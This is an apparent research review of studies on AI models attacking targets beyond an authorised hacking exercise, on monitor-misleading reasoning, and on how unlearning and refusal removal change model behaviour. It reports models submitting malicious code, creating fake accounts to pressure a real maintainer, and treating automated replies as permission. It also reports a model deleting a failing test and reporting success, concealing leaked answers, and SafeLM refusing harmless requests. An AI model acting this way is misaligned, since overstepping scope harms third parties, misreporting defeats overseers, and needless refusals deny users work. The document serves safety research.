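The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied models that use their hacking skills on targets outside an authorised test. The problem became known in July 2026, when Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source software project during a hacking exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code, and tried to manipulate other AI coding assistants. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target by corrupting software the target uses.

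According to OpenAI, the exercise's instructions listed the networks that models were allowed to attack and named several systems that they were not. AISI had given the models live internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the classifiers that normally block cyber attacks. Simon Willison, a software developer, was not surprised that models attacked real targets under these conditions. AISI thinks the behaviour deserves attention because it was possible, sustained and new.

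AISI then built a simulated version to measure how often models do this. Models faced 100 scenarios based on difficult hacking exercises (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). Most began with a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models wrote the responses of the simulated computers and people, so no attack could reach a real system. The researchers again switched off the cyber classifiers. They ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns per run.

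GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 completed none, but it was tested on fewer scenarios. In a typical attack, Astra identified an outside software project that its target seemed to use, wrote malicious code, created a false identity and tried to persuade the maintainer to accept the code. The suggestions in its starting summary had not mentioned this kind of attack.

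These rates do not estimate how often Astra would attack during ordinary use, because AISI designed the scenarios to bring out the behaviour and OpenAI's classifiers would probably have blocked much of it. But some runs ended while the model was still trying to create an account, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

For the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks in early testing, Souly and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. Much of the behaviour therefore depended on Astra treating the original limits as open to interpretation, though the four remaining attacks broke an explicit rule.

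In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received an automated reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and it treated this as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra's requests often gave it a justification for what it was already planning, even though asking permission looks like careful conduct.

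### How much does skill explain?

Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a later AISI test on a well-defended simulated company network, Astra reached the goal in every completed run and Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). This difference in skill could explain the gap in attack rates even if both models were equally likely to start an attack. Suppose each started one in 40% of runs, and Astra reached the last stage in 70% of its attempts and Sol in 15%. Their attack rates would then be 28% and 6%, close to what AISI measured.

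Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on the simulated scenarios and examined the models' written reasoning for not completing an attack.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code (%) | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Out of scope or harmful |
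| Opus 5 | 1 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because of practical obstacles, so a more skilled model with the same attitude might have done so. But skill cannot be the whole explanation, because newer Claude models such as Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 almost never attacked. Their training may have made them more careful. They also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested, whereas Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from greater care and how much from suspicion of a test.

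Astra's result is hard to interpret for a related reason. In 89% of runs, it stated that its tools' responses were fabricated, and it sometimes used this to justify an attack. It might therefore be more careful on the real internet. But some of its evidence for fabrication was wrong. For example, it dismissed a 64-character code as fake because it had counted only 63 characters. It also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. AISI still counts these attacks as violations because the instructions did not permit them even in a simulation.

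In OpenAI's own tests, Astra respected security boundaries and stayed within its authority better than Sol did. AISI's result suggests the opposite, but it comes from a narrow set of hard tasks in which every permitted approach had apparently failed. A model can be more careful in general and still do worse on tasks like these.

### Information that did not change the model's actions

In the July incident, Mythos 5 claimed that the maintainer it was attacking was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They took a summary the model wrote of its work just before submitting the malicious code, and inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation for up to 50 turns. In separate runs from the same point, they asked it directly about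 the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every observed run. When the researchers also added a section with the instruction "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model could therefore state the relevant fact when asked, but the fact had little effect on what it did. A monitor that questioned the model about its situation would have received correct answers but mispredicted its behaviour. Six of the seven models in this experiment showed a similar gap. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. The researchers left Astra out because it suspected a simulation too often.

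Mythos 5's explanations were also skewed towards the claim that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported this claim. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that it comes from training that favours completing tasks, but they lack the training details needed to confirm this.

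Anthropic reportedly found a similar bias in Mythos 5 when it investigated an incident of its own. Its monitor would probably not have flagged the incident, because the model's written reasoning made its actions look acceptable. In this case the reasoning could mislead a monitor by giving a false justification, whereas in the hint experiments it could do so by leaving out an influence on the model.

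### Correlation and cause

In the leaked-answer case, features labelled as cheating became active when the answer appeared, followed by features labelled as avoiding suspicion. This is not enough to conclude that using prohibited information makes a model deceptive, because the labels are interpretations of what tends to activate a feature and can be wrong or incomplete. In Ashuach and colleagues' study, for example, a "flower" feature also responded to viral replication. A label such as "guilt" describes the texts that activate a feature and does not show that the model feels guilty.

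Different tools can also give conflicting results. In one training episode, Mythos Preview deleted a test file that its changes had broken, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The activation verbalizer's output mentioned grading at about 10% of the tokens, but Anthropic found no autoencoder features for grading. Anthropic is inclined to trust the verbalizer and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the right feature. Anthropic did not test whether these internal representations of grading affected the model's behaviour.

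The cases Anthropic describes are also a selected sample, because some came to its attention when a feature was unusually active and others when the conduct was alarming. Suppose a feature for avoiding suspicion is active in nine out of ten cover-ups. If it is active just as often when a model sees a prohibited answer and reports it honestly, we can't use it to predict which models will hide what they saw. The four transcripts in which Mythos Preview turned down a chance to cheat would be a good place to start comparing cover-ups with honest conduct.

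Strong pressure to finish a task may be a third factor that leads a model both to use prohibited information and to hide how it got it. Mythos Preview saw the leaked answer by accident, but pressure could explain why it submitted that answer and disguised its accuracy. In AISI's scenarios, the long list of failed attempts could have a similar effect.

Training could also produce the two behaviours separately. Anthropic cut off transcripts just before an episode of misconduct and had both the final model and the base model it was trained from continue them. The final model cheated on tasks more often than the base model, but engaged in deception and concealment slightly less often. A single tendency towards misconduct would not easily explain that difference.

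Researchers could separate these explanations by building many versions of the database task and randomly assigning each run to one condition in each comparison.

| Comparison | Effect it would measure |
|---|---|
| The search returns the answer or an irrelevant number | Having the information |
| The rules prohibit or permit reading the answer | The prohibition |
| An honest solution is possible or impossible | Task pressure |
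| Researchers suppress the suspected feature or a random direction of equal size | The feature |

Someone who had not seen the feature readings would then judge whether the model hid or misrepresented anything, and the researchers would report every run. If the task could be solved honestly, and concealment rose from 2% when the model was given an irrelevant number to 20% when it was given the answer, that would show that having the answer increased concealment even without an impossible task. If concealment also reached 20% when the model was given an irrelevant number and an impossible task, the pressure of the task could produce concealment without the answer.

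To apply this design to hazardous knowledge, researchers could give a model a virology task and switch its virology module on or off at random. But the task would be harder without the module, and the difficulty might lead the model to cheat. The researchers would therefore also need a second task that became equally hard when they switched off a harmless module, such as GRAM's Lisp module. If the model's conduct changed by the same amount in both tasks, the difficulty would be a more likely cause than the hazardous knowledge.

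## How removing or restricting knowledge changes other behaviour

Making a model unlearn virology, or training it to refuse questions about viruses, changes weights that the model also uses for other subjects. Most methods include some ordinary text or harmless requests to keep the rest of the model's behaviour stable, but these examples protect only the kinds of behaviour they cover. Other behaviour may change, and the developer will find out only by testing for it.

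### Traces left by unlearning

In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) tested whether a classifier could tell an unlearned model from its original. They made two unlearned versions of each of four open chat models (Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B). One version used RMU, which pushes activations on hazardous text towards random noise, and the other used NPO, which trains the model to treat such text as a bad answer.

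The researchers collected each model's answers to 2,900 WMDP questions and 2,900 questions from the general exam MMLU. They trained two classifiers to identify whether an answer came from the original or the RMU version, one using the text of the answer and the other using the model's final-layer activations as it wrote the answer. They then tested both classifiers on new questions from the two exams and on UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chat requests. The table shows how often the classifiers were correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

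| Model | Hazardous questions, from text (%) | General exam, from text (%) | Ordinary chat, from text (%) | Ordinary chat, from activations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 90.6 | 53.7 | 50.1 | 99.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.2 | 78.9 | 67.6 | 99.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.1 | 76.9 | 65.1 | 99.2 |
| Yi-34B | 94.4 | 95.8 | 87.5 | 99.9 |

The high accuracy on hazardous questions is unsurprising, because RMU models often answer them with gibberish. In ordinary chat, however, the text classifier could not detect RMU from Zephyr-7B's replies, while the activation classifier was almost always right. RMU had therefore changed how the model processed conversations unrelated to weapons, even where its wording seemed unaffected.

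NPO left much more obvious traces than RMU. The text classifier's accuracy was about 99% or higher for every model and every kind of question. After NPO, Yi-34B answered some unrelated questions with meaningless strings of tokens. Its score on the general exam fell from 72.4% to 41.5%, whereas RMU lowered it by less than two points.

Chen and colleagues traced the stronger signal in the activations to the layers that RMU alters. They compared the two versions of each model along the direction in which the activations varied most. Along this direction, the versions differed in the middle layers, slightly for Zephyr-7B and clearly for Yi-34B, but not in the final layer. Each layer adds its output to what earlier layers passed on, so the change still reaches the final layer, though in a more complicated form that a small neural network can learn to recognise. Much of the change disappears when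 the model chooses a word, because many slightly different activations lead to the same word.

The text classifier's accuracy also depended on its training examples. When the researchers trained it only on answers to hazardous questions, its accuracy on ordinary chat was below 60% for all three models they reported. A developer who checks a model only on the removed subject could likewise miss changes in its other behaviour.

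These classifiers show that a model has changed, but they don't show whether its behaviour has become worse. They compare each unlearned model with its original, so some of the differences they detect might also appear after any other further training. Chen and colleagues mainly worry that attackers could use the traces to identify models with knowledge worth recovering.

### Resetting the monitor's baseline

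These changes matter for monitoring because a monitor's threshold depends on what the model's activations normally look like. Suppose a monitor's scores for harmless conversations follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it flags any score above 3. It will flag about 1,350 of every million harmless conversations. If unlearning raises every score by 1, the threshold will be only two standard deviations above the new mean, and the monitor will flag about 22,750 per million. If unlearning lowers every score by 1 instead, the monitor will raise fewer false alarms but miss more hazardous conversations.

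Duan found that ordinary fine-tuning often damages probes, but did not test unlearning. The results for RMU suggest that a developer should recheck a probe after unlearning, even if the model still writes normally. The developer would run the same harmless and hazardous prompts through the model before and after unlearning, retrain or repair the probe if necessary, and choose a new threshold using the unlearned model's scores. It should also record how often each version refuses, answers wrongly and breaks rules. It needs the earlier figures to tell what unlearning changed, and the later ones to avoid mistaking a side effect of unlearning for misuse.

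### Removing refusals in one domain

Narrow training can also make a model behave worse in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the original example, researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Paulo and colleagues' model also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after training on bad career advice.

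Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, looked for a similar effect without training on harmful answers. They removed refusals rather than knowledge by collecting requests that a model refused in one domain and using NPO to make those refusals less likely. They did this separately for cybersecurity and for "safety", a group of harmful requests taken from public safety tests, and then measured refusals in seven domains.

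The table shows results for Mistral-7B. For the last column, the researchers removed safety refusals while training the model on refusals from the other domains and on some harmless requests.

| Domain | Original model refuses (%) | Cyber refusals removed (%) | Safety refusals removed (%) | Safety refusals removed, others trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 |
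| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |

Removing cyber refusals had a large effect on only one other domain, but removing safety refusals affected nearly all of them. It lowered cyber refusals by 57 points, about as much as it lowered the safety refusals that the training targeted. The second model, Qwen-7B, showed a similar pattern. Removing its safety refusals reduced its refusal rate from 93% to 13% on cyber requests and from 100% to 62% on bias questions.

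Training on refusals from the other domains helped, but unevenly. Mistral's cyber refusals recovered completely, while its bias refusals regained less than a third of what they had lost. Qwen's cyber refusals recovered only to 55%. This training also requires a developer to guess in advance which domains need protection.

A test of general knowledge would not have revealed these changes. Mistral's score on the general exam fell by only about one point, partly because Mushtaq and colleagues stopped training before it could fall by more than three. They call the spread emergent misalignment, but they measured how often the models refused, which is weaker evidence of misalignment than the malicious answers in the insecure-code experiment. Some of the lost refusals had also been mistaken, since Qwen's refusal rate on a set of harmless prompts fell from 51.5% to 10.5%.

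The researchers think the effect spreads between domains that a model represents in similar ways. In an early layer of Mistral, the direction for cybersecurity was most similar to activations on safety requests, while the direction for safety overlapped with every other domain. Overlap could cause the spread in an invented model that refuses when two activations add up to more than 1. A request for malware produces (1, 0.5), a request for a weapon (0.9, 0.6) and a request for a racist joke (0.1, 1.4), so the model refuses all three. Suppose training to stop it refusing malware multiplies the first activation by 0.3. The sums become 0.80, 0.87 and 1.43, so the model now complies with both the malware and weapon requests, though the training included no weapon requests. It still refuses the joke, because that refusal depends mostly on the second activation.

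The match between overlap and spread is suggestive, but two interventions are too few to show that a developer could use overlap to predict side effects. A model that stops refusing harmful requests may also still recognise them as harmful. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites evidence that a model can retain information about whether a request is harmful while complying with it. A probe that reads this information might keep working after refusals disappear, but the developer would need to check it on the changed model.

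### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Mushtaq and colleagues' models had knowledge of the dangers but had stopped refusing. A developer who filters training data has the opposite problem of teaching a model to refuse questions about a subject it has learned little about. Rathi and Radford tested this kind of refusal training on their 1.8-billion-parameter models, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous biology. They fine-tuned each model to decline health questions and answer general requests normally, then tested it on new examples of both.

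The results depended on the filtering method. The model whose training data had placeholders instead of medical tokens refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of general requests. The model whose training data included medical tokens, but which wasn't trained to predict them, refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The model trained on data with whole medical documents removed over-refused, declining general requests almost as often as health questions.

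Token filtering therefore did not prevent a model from learning to refuse, and in one version it helped. Rathi and Radford give the same explanation for this as for their probe results, which is that medical terms are unfamiliar to the filtered model, so it can easily recognise and decline questions full of them.

This explanation also implies that a model that finds all of virology unfamiliar could learn to decline every question about viruses, but would have much more trouble refusing one about making a virus more dangerous while still answering the student's question about soap and norovirus. Rathi and Radford accept that filtering does not allow such fine control among the subjects it removes. Their experiment didn't require it, because the models had to refuse every health question.

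Refusal training is still necessary after filtering. Before refusal training, some of the filtered models gave fluent but false answers to health questions, such as that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer. A model that has no knowledge of a danger may be unable to identify the questions it should decline to answer.

### Whether knowing a danger helps a model handle it

Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that can't avoid security flaws it knows nothing about. This is part of a broader argument that a model must understand a danger to handle it well. The best evidence for that argument comes from tasks where a model must separate hazardous questions from harmless ones on the same subject.

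Lee, Han and Yun (2026) introduce a method called Token Inoculation in *Mark, Don't Erase*. They first insert a special marker before hazardous sentences in biology papers and train a finished chat model on the result. They then fine-tune the model on questions about hazardous biology, training it to give the hazardous answer when the marker comes before the answer and to refuse when there is no marker. The company running the model never inserts the marker during normal use, so the model should refuse.

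The researchers compared this with ordinary refusal training, RMU and NPO on Qwen2.5-14B. They asked open-ended versions of the WMDP biology questions and of harmless virology questions from the general exam. The column for usable details counts hazardous answers, correct or not, in which at least one of three language models found specifics such as procedures or quantities.

| Version | Hazardous questions refused (%) | Hazardous questions answered wrongly (%) | Hazardous answers with usable details (%) | Harmless virology refused (%) | Harmless virology correct (%) |
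|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 56.7 | 45.0 | 0.0 | 34.3 |
| Token Inoculation | 87.9 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| Refusal training | 94.7 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 48.2 | 21.7 |
| RMU | 0.4 | 91.2 | 13.8 | 0.0 | 24.7 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 97.5 | 16.9 | 0.0 | 5.4 |

Models given ordinary refusal training revealed the fewest details but refused nearly half of the harmless questions. Models given Token Inoculation refused far fewer harmless questions. The unlearned models almost never refused, so a user would receive a wrong answer with no sign that the developer had removed anything. Some of those wrong answers still contained details the judges thought someone could act on.

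The more selective refusals came from training the model on hazardous answers alongside refusals. The table alone doesn't show that knowledge caused them, because ordinary refusal training also started from the original Qwen model and did nothing to erase its knowledge, yet the resulting model over-refused.

Lee and colleagues therefore ran a randomised experiment. They varied the share of correct answers in the marked examples from 30% to 100% and kept the refusals and all the other data the same. For each of 24 training runs, they measured how much hazardous biology the model could still answer with the marker present, and how selective its refusals were without it:

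selectivity = 1 − (share of harmless virology questions refused) / (share of hazardous questions refused)

A model that refuses both kinds of question equally often scores 0, and one that refuses only hazardous questions scores 1. The figures in the table give scores of 0.66 for Token Inoculation and 0.49 for ordinary refusal training. Across the 24 runs, models that could answer more of the hazardous questions also tended to refuse more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54 (1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly). The correlation was 0.68 when the training data contained longer written answers.

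This is the strongest evidence that knowledge helps, but the low-accuracy runs had learned wrong answers to many of the questions. The experiment therefore compared well-taught models with badly taught ones. Lee and colleagues did not test a model that had never seen the material, which might behave differently.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) supports the same side of the argument with research on toxic language. The researchers trained models of about a billion parameters on the same clean web text, adding different amounts of posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the data. Models trained on more of these posts produced more toxic text but were also better at recognising it. Probes for toxicity were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model with the most 4chan data than in the model with none. When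 the researchers pushed activations away from toxicity, models with some 4chan data became less toxic than the model without any, but only up to a certain proportion of 4chan data.

They attribute this to a cleaner internal representation. If vᵢ is the direction for one feature, scaled to length 1, they define its entanglement as its greatest overlap with any other feature's direction:

entanglement of feature i = largest |vᵢ·vⱼ| over all other features j

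Suppose a model represents toxicity with the direction (1, 0) and sarcasm with (0.8, 0.6). Their entanglement is 0.8, so pushing activations away from toxicity also removes much of the sarcasm. In very small test models, a feature became less entangled as researchers added more examples of it. If the same is true of toxicity, adding more toxic examples could let a developer suppress it with less damage to other features.

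### Facts and tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues consider the toxicity results compatible with their own success in filtering out hazardous biology. They suggest that exposure to bad examples helps a model control propensities, such as using toxic language or trying to comply with harmful requests. A model can be rude without specialised facts, so filtering cannot easily remove that ability. But detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, and a model that never sees those documents learns little that it could reveal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

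The distinction between knowledge and propensity explains many of the results, but a safe answer often needs both. Declining to help with a weapon is a propensity, while deciding whether a virology question could help with one may take precise knowledge. Rathi and Radford's models could refuse a whole subject without knowledge of it, whereas Lee and colleagues' models had to refuse some questions within a subject and answer others. Models therefore seem able to refuse broadly without knowledge of a subject, but there is more reason to doubt that they can refuse selectively without it.

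Selective refusal also has a drawback, because Token Inoculation keeps the hazardous knowledge in the model and deliberately trains the model further in using it. Lee and colleagues assume that only the company running the model has its weights, and they don't claim to protect a model that anyone can download. For such a model, the filtered models' resistance to retraining may matter more than a few unnecessary refusals.

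Replacing hazardous facts with false ones did not work when O'Brien and colleagues tried it. Further training on biology papers altered to contain misinformation often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, perhaps because it made the models better at exploiting cues in the test questions.

### Filtered models in ordinary use

There is little evidence on whether filtered models behave differently in everyday conversation. O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They had not trained their models as chatbots, so they couldn't measure how the models would behave with users, and they warn that removing so much text may affect behaviour in ways that standard tests do not measure. Rathi and Radford trained their models to chat and found no major decline in the quality of answers to general requests,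 though these models were smaller and far less capable than commercial ones.

Safety measures during main training can make a model overcautious. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that SafeLM, whose main training included such measures, tended to refuse harmless requests. It declined to write about a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare because the style was not appropriate, and to design an advertisement for nappies because the product was for children. These two examples don't show how common the problem is, or whether filtering or some other part of SafeLM's training caused it.

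Adding training data may also affect a model's behaviour more than removing it. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems improved models' behaviour more than only filtering out discussion of misbehaving ones. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' view of propensities, but the added and filtered text was about AI systems rather than hazardous science.

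A direct test of filtering would need at least three models with identical chat and refusal training: one trained on all the data, one trained without the hazardous documents, and one trained with an equal amount of randomly chosen text removed instead. The third model would show how much of any change came from having less training data. Researchers could compare how often each model refused harmless requests, invented answers or misled users, both on the filtered subject and on unrelated ones.
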